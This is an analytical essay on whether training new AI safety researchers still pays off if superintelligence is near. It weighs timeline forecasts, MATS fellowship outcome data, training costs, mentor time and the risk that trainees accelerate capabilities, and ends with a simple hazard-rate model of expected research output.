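# Is it worth training new AI safety researchers if superintelligence may be near?

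## What is the argument that it is too late to train researchers?

AI safety researchers work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Some work on technical problems, such as how to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and others work on the rules that companies and governments should follow. The field is small. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts it at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, though this is an unsigned wiki page and so only a rough guide. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work, and they spend part of their money on recruiting and training new people, which they call capacity building.

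Suppose a funder has a fixed sum to give away this year. She can pay for a cohort of trainees or for a year of research by people who already work in the field. The year of research is direct work, meaning research, policy or engineering that itself reduces risk, and she will see results within months. The trainees will produce little at first, and senior researchers will have to spend time supervising them instead of doing their own research. The trainees may go on to work in the field for decades, but not if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, is three years away. Some people conclude that the money for the cohort would be wasted.

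The training lag, which is the time from the start of a person's training to their first useful work, varies greatly between forms of training. Short courses teach the main arguments and methods over some weeks, mostly through set readings and discussion. Mentored fellowships such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pair each participant with an experienced researcher for a few months on a research project. University groups introduce students to the field through reading groups and small projects, often years before those students could take a job in it. Doctorates take several years, though doctoral students usually publish research along the way. An argument against doctorates may therefore not apply to a ten-week fellowship.

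### The premises

*Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the steps between planning a training programme and getting research from it. Organisers plan the programme, run it, improve it over several rounds and then expand it. Participants complete it, advance in their careers until they can do useful research, and then have to do the research. On a naive count, five cohorts yield five times as many researchers as one, so a programme that stops after its first cohort has needed all the start-up work but produced only a fifth as many researchers. The post therefore treats short timelines as bad news for people building the field, because an early end removes the later cohorts and also cuts short the careers of the first.

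The full argument has four premises:

1. Training yields useful work only after a substantial lag.
2. There is a deadline, a date after which a human researcher's further work no longer affects the outcome.
3. The deadline will probably come before the lag ends, or soon after.
4. If so, the same money and supervision would reduce risk more if funders spent them on something else, such as direct work by existing researchers.

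It follows that funders should spend them on something else.

The deadline for new researchers to contribute may come before superintelligence arrives. A company may settle how it will train the decisive system months before the system is finished, and a safety method discovered after that would come too late to be used in it. AI systems may also take over safety research before they reach superintelligence, which would leave new human researchers with less to contribute.

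People who reply that training is quick deny premise 1. They can point out that an experienced machine-learning researcher who changes subject needs far less preparation than an undergraduate does. People who think humans will still have to direct and check safety research after AI systems do most of it deny premise 2, because trained people would then stay useful after very capable AI arrives. People who reply that nobody knows the date deny premise 3. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, makes this reply. He gives transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of science) only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and he counts training students among the slow projects that the field probably undervalues.

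Premise 4 deserves more attention than it gets. It concerns the alternative to training, and premises 1 to 3 do not establish it. If existing researchers already have all the money they can use, another grant to them achieves little, and training can be a better use of the money even when most of its value will be lost. A second objection to premise 4 is that a trainee who gets fifteen years of work instead of two may accomplish so much that even a modest chance of those fifteen years justifies the training, despite a good chance that it achieves nothing.

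Defenders of premise 4 answer that effort has more leverage if AI comes soon, meaning that each unit of effort improves the outcome more, because few people are working on the problem and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes this. It describes several cases, including one in which AI systems fully automate AI research only by the end of 2045. Today's safety community would by then have had about twenty more years to understand the problem and gather resources, although it might lack good ways to spend the money if the field had become crowded or the leading projects had moved to China. In that case, trainees would have ample time to become senior researchers, but an extra researcher would add less if the field were crowded.

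### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who say it is too late to train researchers may mean that training is worthless because the trainee will contribute nothing before superintelligence arrives. Or they may be making the weaker claim that training is worth less than the best alternative use of the same resources.

An example with invented figures shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose training one person costs as much as one researcher-year of direct work, meaning a year of work by one competent safety researcher, with the supervisor's time included. Suppose also that the trainee starts contributing after two years, and that somebody else pays her salary from then on. If the deadline is eighteen months away, she contributes nothing and the strong claim is true. If it is two and a half years away, the funder gets half a researcher-year for the price of one. Training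 then has some value, but less than direct work, so only the weak claim is true. If the deadline is six years away, the funder gets four researcher-years for the price of one, and both claims are false. The break-even point is three years, when the trainee has contributed one year of work.

The strong claim requires near-certainty about the date, because it fails if there is any appreciable chance that the trainee will finish in time. The weak claim is much easier to defend but much harder to test, because it depends on what else the money could buy. It could be true even with a deadline thirty years off, if direct work were good enough. It can also hold for doctorates but not fellowships, or for the hundredth place on a fellowship but not the tenth. The relevant measure for a funder is marginal value, the difference that one more unit of money or labour makes given what others already do.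 *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* makes a weak claim, that movement-building projects have much less impact when timelines are short. Some people hold the strong claim about particular groups, and say that if AI with human-level general ability were five years away, recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

Both claims depend on when the deadline falls, which nobody knows. A view about it is therefore best stated as a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some specified level. A short timeline puts much of the probability within about five years. Ord argues for keeping the distribution wide because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of their own, and because many of those people give wide distributions when they write down their full forecasts.

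Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the best example. He has a reputation for expecting superintelligence very soon. In March 2026 Ord reported Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three features of this distribution matter for planning.

- The mode, the single most likely year, was 2028. Kokotajlo nevertheless gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then.
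- The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030.
- The tail, the stretch of low probability far to the right, was long. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

His forecast is skewed to the right, so its median falls later than its mode, and neither number shows how much probability lies in the tail. The forecast gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. A trainee who starts now would have almost no career in the first case and a long one in the last. Planning only for the second case because it is the likeliest would ignore the spread of probabilities, which is the information a funder most needs.

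Readers confuse the mode of a forecast with its median often enough that forecasters have had to correct them. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many people took the year as a firm prediction. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that Kokotajlo's view then changed and the draft was not updated to match.

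Median forecasts also change often. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 by November. It moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026 and has moved earlier again since. A funder who set her training budget by that median alone would have raised it through 2025 and cut it through 2026, while many of the people she funded were still in training.

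### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for the Automated Coder, which the project revised slightly in August. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the dates forward sharply.

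Other forecasters' estimates are spread widely around these. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, gave an estimate for superintelligence in an interview that November. HeadTopics reported it in Japanese in *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and its figures below come from its list of questions on general AI as of July 2026.

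| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026, in HeadTopics | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
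| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
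| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it arrives before 2100: median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The November update by Lifland and colleagues relies heavily on a report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that AI progress there now runs at roughly twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive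 in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways. The runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the trend in workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. OpenAI published richer data on its own models that same month and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in the rate of progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the OpenAI figures to argue that the length of real research task OpenAI's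 models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or the trend in METR's tests would predict. It makes little or no use of Anthropic data, because the company has not released any of comparable detail. So the METR report is a good reason to move probability towards 2027, but not to put nearly all of it there.

If the November forecasts are right, there is still a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes in 2028 or later, even if nobody slows development down. Christiano's one-in-three estimate leaves a two-in-three chance that what he forecasts does not happen. Neither estimate supports the strong claim against training that produces useful researchers within a year, but both make the weak claim more plausible than it was in the spring, especially for doctorates.

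The forecasts in the table conflict less than their dates suggest, because they are for different events. An Automated Coder could exist while human researchers still chose every question worth studying, so it may come well before the deadline, while superintelligence may come after the deadline. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project since August also leave out any pause or regulation, either of which would push the deadline back. Ord chose his loose milestone for planning, because he wants to know by when a person's work must have had its effect. A precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote workers, is easier to verify, but a planner then needs a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline. The first forecast can also depend on how hard the last 1% of jobs are to automate.

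None of the forecasters in the table dates the deadline itself. The closest event is the "point of no return", which thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists among the events people mean by a timeline. It is the time when human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change how things turn out. He thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass that point during 2027. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year at somewhat under 50%. He criticizes plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

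## How long does training take, and what does it cost?

The argument against training assumes that new researchers take a long time to become useful, but how long they take depends on when one starts counting. In 2015, someone gave Marius Hobbhahn, then in his first week at university, a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Hobbhahn studied cognitive science and computer science, began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and started doing safety research on the side in 2022. Early in 2023 he paused the doctorate to join the MATS fellowship, and by May of that year MATS alumni had founded Apollo Research, the safety organisation he now runs. His training took about eight years if counted from when he received the book, but a few months if counted from the start of the fellowship. Training programmes use the later starting point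 when they publish their results.

### Fellowships

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. Its main phase takes 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, roughly 80% of applicants for the extension are accepted. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 75% of all fellows continue. A fellow who continues therefore spends 9 to 15 months in the programme, but she does research from the start, so her first useful work can come well before the end.

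MATS followed up with the 36 scholars in its spring 2024 extension about five months after they finished. Three-quarters had published results, including forum posts and code as well as papers. Conferences had accepted 57% of those results, which works out to about 43% of the group. About 61% of the scholars were working full time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. If the extension still ran for four months, as it had in 2023, the follow-up came about a year after they began the main programme.

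The extension scholars were a selected group, since only some of the main programme's 63 scholars went on to the extension. At the end of the main programme, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. That looks optimistic beside the 43%, although some of the papers may still have been under review.

A larger MATS survey gives a rough idea of how quickly publications appear. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni responded, and MATS could match 106 of them to a programme. The table combines people who did only the main phase with those who also did the extension.

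| Programme | Respondents | Published anything since | Published at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The summer 2025 fellows answered during their programme or just after it, and more than a third already had a publication. Among fellows who had started about six months before them, 73% had one. The figure for summer 2024 fellows is almost the same, which suggests that most fellows who publish do so within about nine months of starting. Papers at top conferences take longer, partly because conferences have fixed deadlines and months of review.

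The survey has serious weaknesses. Alumni chose whether to answer, and only 123 of the 446 people MATS had trained by the end of that year did so (about 28%). People with a good job and a paper to report are more likely to fill in such a form. There was no control group. The employer figures can't be used as a record of current jobs, because they list 94% of the latest extension group at safety organisations and 100% of the same group at frontier AI companies. The summary of what alumni valued also conflicts with the count beneath it. It ranks connections and a stronger CV well ahead of skills, but 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with professional connections.

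The best-known figure about MATS is that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme, gave this figure for all 446 fellows in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He counted independent researchers living on grants as working in AI safety. A few months later, when the total had reached 527, MATS claimed 80% only for alumni who had finished before 2025. The narrower claim is better to rely on because it excludes people who have had little time to find or leave a job. But it describes alumni at least a year after the programme, so it doesn't show how soon they started working in AI safety.

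It also doesn't show how much of the result is due to MATS. According to Kidd, the programme accepts around 7% of applicants who complete the whole application, and in practice it requires some earlier research output. People who meet that standard might have done well without any training. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

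Other fellowships seem to have similar results, though the evidence is thinner. An analyst went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, by hand and found that the share still working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure. The analyst used AI tools and quick personal judgement to decide who counted, and warned that the results were only a rough indication. About 12% of the fellows had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11% did another afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 7% at MATS but 20% at ERA, which seems to take people at an earlier stage. For someone who needs it, a second fellowship adds at least three months to the lag, and usually more because she has to wait for the next intake.

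### Courses, student groups and doctorates

Short courses rarely lead straight to research and mainly prepare people for the next step. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd recommends a course such as BlueDot Impact's online one, mainly so that fellows do not discover halfway through a project that they cannot see how it fits into the field. The lag for a course is therefore its few weeks plus the lag of whatever follows, including the months spent on applications.

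Student groups reach people earlier, so it takes longer before those people start working in the field. Gabriel Wu joined a weekly discussion of catastrophic risks as a first-year student at Harvard and later directed the university's AI safety group. He then did a bootcamp, an internship and work with another research organisation before joining OpenAI's alignment staff. Some students start work before they finish their degrees. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, before helping to teach it. He expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks, then took a semester off to work there as an intern. Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), collected these accounts from people whose work she considered valuable. They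 show how fast the route can be for someone very able, but they are weak evidence about the average member of a student group.

Doctorates take the longest, but Kidd still advises many aspiring researchers to stay in academia and get one. He says that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and that most of the people who have started new lines of safety research spent a long time in science doctorates or a comparable setting. About 15% of MATS fellows already have a doctorate when they start, so part of what a twelve-week fellowship appears to achieve is due to earlier university training.

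Some safety work also requires experience that short programmes can't provide. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said that putting safety methods into a frontier company's products takes senior engineering skills, which people typically build over years in industry. Those companies mostly fill such posts from their own staff. For governance jobs, employers wanted people who had worked in government, because reading doesn't teach people how an agency or a legislature operates. They also complained that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. MATS has now launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with ambitious agendas, reasoning that foundational problems often take years of sustained work.

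Bergal is more optimistic about the lag. Asked in 2026 whether short timelines should make funders prefer direct work, she replied that she had seen many people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. She concluded that most capacity building still looks very good even on very short timelines, except for programmes aimed at much younger people, such as high-school students. She did not count the cases or define useful work. As a funder she sees many careers, but she is more likely to hear about the successful ones, and her own team pays for the programmes. The MATS figures are consistent with her claim as it applies to the stronger entrants to fellowships, but they do not show that it applies to everyone who signs up for a course.

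The table gives lags that seem reasonable on this evidence. Only the fellowship row is based on survey data. The other rows are rough judgements based on individual careers and the usual length of degrees.

| Training | Usual length | From start of training to first useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Short course | Weeks | Depends on the next step |
| Intensive bootcamp | Weeks | A few months, for people who already have strong technical skills |
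| Mentored fellowship | 10–12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
| Student group | One to four years, part-time | One to four years, less for students who take time off |
| Doctorate | Three to six years | One to two years to a first paper, longer to independence |

Premise 1 is therefore weak for selective fellowships and strong for student groups and doctorates. With a deadline eighteen months away, a typical MATS fellow would still have some time to contribute, but a first-year student who means to finish her degree would have almost none.

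### Do the programmes change what people do?

A short lag is worth little if the same people would have become safety researchers anyway. Coefficient Giving tried to measure its influence on careers by surveying people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, in 2020 and 2023. Those surveyed included staff at AI companies and at research and policy organisations, along with promising people at the start of their careers. The surveys asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting any answers. In 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. The published count of influences covers 329 respondents.

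Bergal uses the result to answer people who think careers are too chaotic for anyone to influence on purpose. The result is reasonable evidence that many people who now do this work took part in the programmes on their way into it, but much weaker evidence that they would have done something else without the programmes.

The survey covered only people who had entered the field or were close to it. If 1,000 students joined a group and 50 went on to work in AI safety, 40 of whom would have done so anyway, the group would have added only ten people, even though all 50 might honestly name it as a major influence. A survey of those 50 could not show whether the group had added ten people or all 50, and it would leave out the other 950 students. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Some respondents may also have felt obliged to a funder that their employers depended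 on.

Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, received one of its career grants and did a fellowship at GovAI, a governance research centre. He calls both very important to his career. He thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that they made him useful much faster. In a survey of influences, his answer would look the same as that of someone who would never have entered the field without such support.

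With a near deadline, however, speeding up someone's training can be worth nearly as much as recruiting someone new. Suppose the deadline is three years away. A fellowship that makes a researcher useful after one year instead of two adds one researcher-year. Recruiting someone who would never have entered the field otherwise, and who also takes a year to train, adds two. If the deadline is twenty years away, the fellowship still adds one researcher-year, but the recruit adds nineteen. Whether a trainee would have come anyway therefore matters less to someone who expects superintelligence soon.

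At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if the programme had not existed. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said independent alignment research with one. Others would have been working at technology companies (21%) or taking classes (13%). These answers are guesses about one winter, not a whole career, but they suggest that about a third of the cohort would have been doing safety research anyway, though less well.

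### The cost in money

For summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. For the 10-week autumn programme, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. For the 12 weeks from January 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget to at most $16,000 a month for technical fellows. Stipend and computing could together cost about $62,000 for a technical fellow, or about $40,000 for a policy fellow. Actual spending on computing is probably lower, because Kidd said most fellows spent nowhere near all of the earlier, smaller budget.

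On The Cognitive Revolution, he guessed that FAR.AI, a non-profit safety laboratory, paid its research scientists about $100,000 to $170,000 a year. He believed that METR offered more than $300,000 for most roles, and he thought a junior engineer at a frontier AI company could earn about $350,000. So a place on the main programme costs well under a year's salary for one researcher, even at a non-profit that pays modestly.

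The cost per additional researcher is higher, since some fellows leave the field and others would have joined it anyway. A favourable estimate starts with the summer 2026 package of $27,000 and adds a six-month extension at $5,000 a month for 75% of fellows, for an average of $49,500 per fellow. If 80% end up in safety work, and 63% of those would not have done it otherwise, the funder pays about $98,000 per additional researcher. The 63% excludes the share of MATS scholars who expected to do alignment research anyway.

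An unfavourable estimate starts from the full $62,000 and adds a year's extension at $6,400 a month, again for 75% of fellows. It assumes that only 61% end up in safety work, which is the share in full-time work after the spring 2024 extension, and that only 30% of those are additional. This gives a cost of about $650,000 per additional researcher. At a salary of $170,000, the earlier estimate equals seven months' pay and this one nearly four years' pay. Both estimates leave out housing, offices and staff, and assume that extension stipends match those of the main programme. The previous section's example, in which training one person cost as much as one researcher-year, is towards the low end of this range.

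Universities and public research funders usually pay for doctorates, so a small grant from a philanthropist may redirect several years of work.

### The cost in mentors' time

Supervision by senior researchers is scarcer than money. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise newcomers. Each can supervise only a few people well, so organisations with money to hire look for candidates who need almost no supervision and turn away promising ones who need more. Because a bad hire would use up so much of a senior person's time, employers put great weight on a recommendation from a researcher they trust, which is one reason fellowships have become a route into jobs. Internal limits on headcount stopped some of the larger organisations from hiring even when they had people free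 to supervise.

MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative survey. MATS chose the organisations itself, mostly on the technical side, and held few interviews about governance. It also has an interest in the answer, because it exists to prepare people for these employers. But a shortage of mentors is an awkward finding for a training programme, since it limits how far the programme can usefully grow. Kidd describes the same pressure inside the companies. He says managers at OpenAI each look after 10 to 20 people, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. With teams that large, a candidate has to be good enough to justify the extra management.

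Trainees take up mentors' time well before they apply for jobs. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of MATS mentors said that one more scholar would have slowed their own projects. In return, scholars often work on their mentor's research agenda, and the programme employs research managers who take over some of the coaching. The managers' help was small. The median mentor in that cohort estimated that a research manager gave them four extra productive hours over the whole programme.

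To estimate the mentor-years needed for one additional safety researcher, add up the hours a mentor spends on each fellow, divide by the share of fellows who become additional safety researchers, and convert the result to years. At an acceptance rate of 7%, there are about fourteen completed applications for each place. Reviewing them would take a mentor a little over two hours at ten minutes each, or about ten hours at 45 minutes each. The weekly hours of supervision are assumptions that range from a brief weekly meeting to close collaboration.

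| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on selection, per fellow | 2 | 10 |
| Main programme | 1 hour a week for 10 weeks | 4 hours a week for 12 weeks |
| Extension, for 75% of fellows | 1 hour a week for 26 weeks | 3 hours a week for 52 weeks |
| Total hours per fellow | 31.5 | 175 |
| Fellows who end up in safety work | 80% | 61% |
| Share of those who are additional | 63% | 30% |
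| Hours per additional researcher | 63 | 956 |
| Extra supervision in her first job | None | 150 hours |
| Mentor-years, at 1,800 hours a year | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The low estimate is about a week and a half of a senior researcher's time, and the high one is more than seven months. The difference is due more to the mentor's hours than to doubts about who is additional. Neither estimate subtracts the help that fellows give to their mentors' research, which would lower both. Neither accounts for the higher value of a mentor's time, which may be the larger omission, because a senior researcher who can set the direction of a whole team is worth several beginners. If one year of a senior researcher's time is worth three years of a new researcher's, then after the training lag the new researcher has to work for about five weeks on the low estimate, and almost two years on the high one, to make up for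 the mentoring.

This gives some support to Premise 4. A funder cannot just hire more senior researchers, so training that depends on them competes with the best existing research for their time. The shortage eases only when today's trainees become mentors, and they may not have time to do so if superintelligence is near. Courses and student groups use far less of senior researchers' time per person, but leave people further from being able to work. Demand for trainees may also fall, since MATS's interviewees expect automation to reduce the need for junior technical staff within two to five years.

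### Do trainees go on to speed up AI development?

Some critics think trainees may not only fail to contribute but also do harm. Safety programmes teach skills close to those that AI companies hire for in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. If enough trainees take such jobs, training could make superintelligence arrive sooner.

The available counts suggest that most alumni do not go into capabilities work. According to a statement from within MATS, its alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles 8 to 1. One outside reading of the alumni data, which left out independent researchers, found 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety. The analyst who examined the nine fellowships estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, were working at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The counts cover different groups, and a job title can be a poor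 guide to what someone's work does.

If eight people go into safety for every one who goes into capabilities, training does net harm only if the average capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. In May 2023, MATS argued that one more of its typical scholars working on safety would outweigh the harm from 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things with little bearing on the danger, such as image generation, and because safety research had more easy gains left. A later estimate from within MATS put the break-even point at one safety researcher to about a hundred capabilities researchers, though its author thought one to ten was not crazy either.

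A simple model shows where a figure like one to ten could come from. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. A defender of MATS once used these invented numbers to point out that the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. Suppose also that AI progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. The 5% increase in their number then shortens the time to the deadline from five years to about 4.76. The 1,000 existing safety researchers lose roughly 240 researcher-years in total, while the 500 new ones add about 2,400. The gain is ten times the loss, even though half the programme's people went into capabilities. In this model, the benefit disappears only when the programme produces ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, which is the starting ratio between the two fields.

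The most damaging criticism of the model is that it treats all capabilities researchers as alike. The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can loosely be traced to earlier efforts to get talented people interested in the risks of AI. A person who starts a frontier company may accelerate the field more than thousands of ordinary employees, but a ratio of careers would barely reflect these few cases. Another objection is that some safety work also speeds up development. A method that makes today's models more reliable makes them easier to sell, and it may not carry over to much more capable systems. On that view, some of the eight people counted as safety researchers in the 8 to 1 ratio belong on the capabilities side.

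MATS defended itself in 2023 by saying that most of its scholars would have gone into AI anyway, since the median scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. It also said that it selected for concern about catastrophic risk and paid much less than an industry internship. The first point is plausible, but it reduces the programme's credit as well as its blame, because scholars who would have gone into AI anyway might also have gone into safety research anyway. Critics later replied to the point about selection that a fellowship leading to some of the best-paid jobs in the world will attract people who mainly want those jobs, and will do so more as it becomes more prestigious.

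Bergal replies that anyone who blames capacity building for the founding of the AI companies should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She does not think the resulting acceleration of AI was large enough to lose the world much useful time, and she expects that without that movement the world would be facing the same dangers with less understanding and preparation. She adds that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that any further acceleration from training programmes is likely to be much smaller than in the past.

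Her judgement of the past is hard to test because it compares the actual world with an imagined one, which reasonable people can imagine differently. Her second point bears more directly on a funder's decision today. A funder cannot undo the founding of OpenAI, and one more cohort adds a few people to an industry that already recruits widely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, makes much the same point about consistent accounting but does not think it justifies every programme. He expects some capacity building to be extremely good and some extremely bad, depending mostly on where it sends people. He thinks the bad kind steers them into jobs whose incentives favour building more powerful AI, and the good kind into jobs where they mainly help others understand what is happening. If he is right, a funder should look at where a programme's alumni work and what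 those employers reward, as well as how many have "safety" in their job titles.

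## How much value does a near deadline remove?

After *The Precipice* came out, Toby Ord thought transformative AI was too close to leave time for another book. He has since concluded that he gave this argument too much weight. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher and write it, and another year or more after publication for it to influence people. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within those five years, in which case the book would come too late. Otherwise, the book is worth as much as he would have estimated without considering AI, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value.

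Ord thinks the same reasoning applies to other work that takes years to produce results, such as completing a PhD, founding a research field or training promising students in AI safety. Most of these would be worth less than quicker projects if only the next three years counted. But he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His reason is that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

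Ord's own forecast suggests that the risk of being too late would rarely change the ranking of options. An option that keeps 80% of its value stays ahead if it was more than 1.25 times as good as the quickest alternative. His forecast gives about a 57% chance that transformative AI will not arrive within ten years, so a ten-year project would have to be about 1.75 times as good. Those leads are small if the best option is often several times better. Ord's guess of one half must therefore depend a good deal on his other reason for favouring quick work, that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later.

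### A career that the deadline cuts short

In Ord's calculation, a book is either in time or too late, but a researcher produces work year after year, and the deadline can arrive at any point in her career. Take a student who would finish a doctorate in five years and then do research for 35. Suppose the yearly risk of the deadline arriving is constant, with a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the first five years. She has the same 80% chance of finishing in time as Ord's book, but on average she gets only about 14 of her 35 years of research. Training her therefore keeps 40% of its value, half the share that the book keeps. Still, 14 years of research is a lot to gain from one doctorate. The number of years left is a better guide to whether training is worthwhile than the percentage lost.

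To calculate that number, take each future year in which she could work and multiply it by the survival probability, the chance that the deadline has not arrived by then. Then add up the results from the end of her training onward. If S(t) is the survival probability after t years and L is the training lag, then

expected output = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = L onward.

The simplest assumption about S(t) is a constant hazard rate, h. The deadline is then equally likely to arrive in any given month, provided it has not arrived already, and S(t) = exp(-ht). The sum becomes

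expected output = exp(-hL) / h researcher-years.

Here exp(-hL) is the chance that she finishes training before the deadline, and 1/h is the average time she has left after that if she does. At h = 0.2, the deadline has an 18% chance of arriving each year, and someone who finishes in time has five years left on average. A trainee with a three-year lag has a 55% chance of finishing in time, so her expected output is 55% of five years, or 2.7 researcher-years. At h = 0.5, the yearly chance is 39% and the average time left is two years.

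| Training lag | h = 0.2 (median deadline 3.5 years away) | h = 0.5 (median deadline 1.4 years away) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.1 researcher-years | 1.2 researcher-years |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 0.16 |

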